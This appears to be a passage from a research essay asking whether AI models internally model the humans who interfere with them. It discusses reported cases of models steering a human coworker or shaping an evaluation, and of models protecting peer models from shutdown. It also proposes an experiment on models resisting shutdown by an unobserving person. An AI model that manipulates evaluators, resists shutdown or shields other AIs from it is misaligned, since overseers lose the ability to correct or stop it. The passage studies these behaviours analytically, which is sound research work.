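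The idea that an AI models its interferer is more plausible when the AI acts on people directly. Anthropic's 2026 collection of case studies describes models that tried to shape an evaluation or steer a human coworker. Steering someone on purpose takes some information about how that person will react. However, a language model might also produce persuasive text because it has learned from so much of it, without predicting anything about the particular reader. The evidence that the model represents the coworker would be stronger if it changed its approach after learning that the coworker already knew what it was doing.

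Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggested that this might reflect patterns in human writing, a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity among AIs. The increase does little to distinguish these explanations, since under all three a model has more opportunity to protect another model if it knows about it. The models had to take their peers into account, but protecting a peer needn't involve any information about the people shutting it down.

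The shutdown studies relied on models' behavior and what they wrote about their reasoning, whereas the studies of evaluation awareness altered activations but didn't involve a shutdown. Combining the two methods would give a more direct test. A shutdown experiment could have two versions, one in which a person is about to stop the AI and one in which a timer is, with the same warning and consequences. If the AI resisted the person only when told that the person wasn't watching, and altering its internal representation of what the person could see changed its choice, it would be using an interferer model. If it resisted the person and the timer equally often, and the alteration made no difference, an effect model would be enough to explain its behavior.
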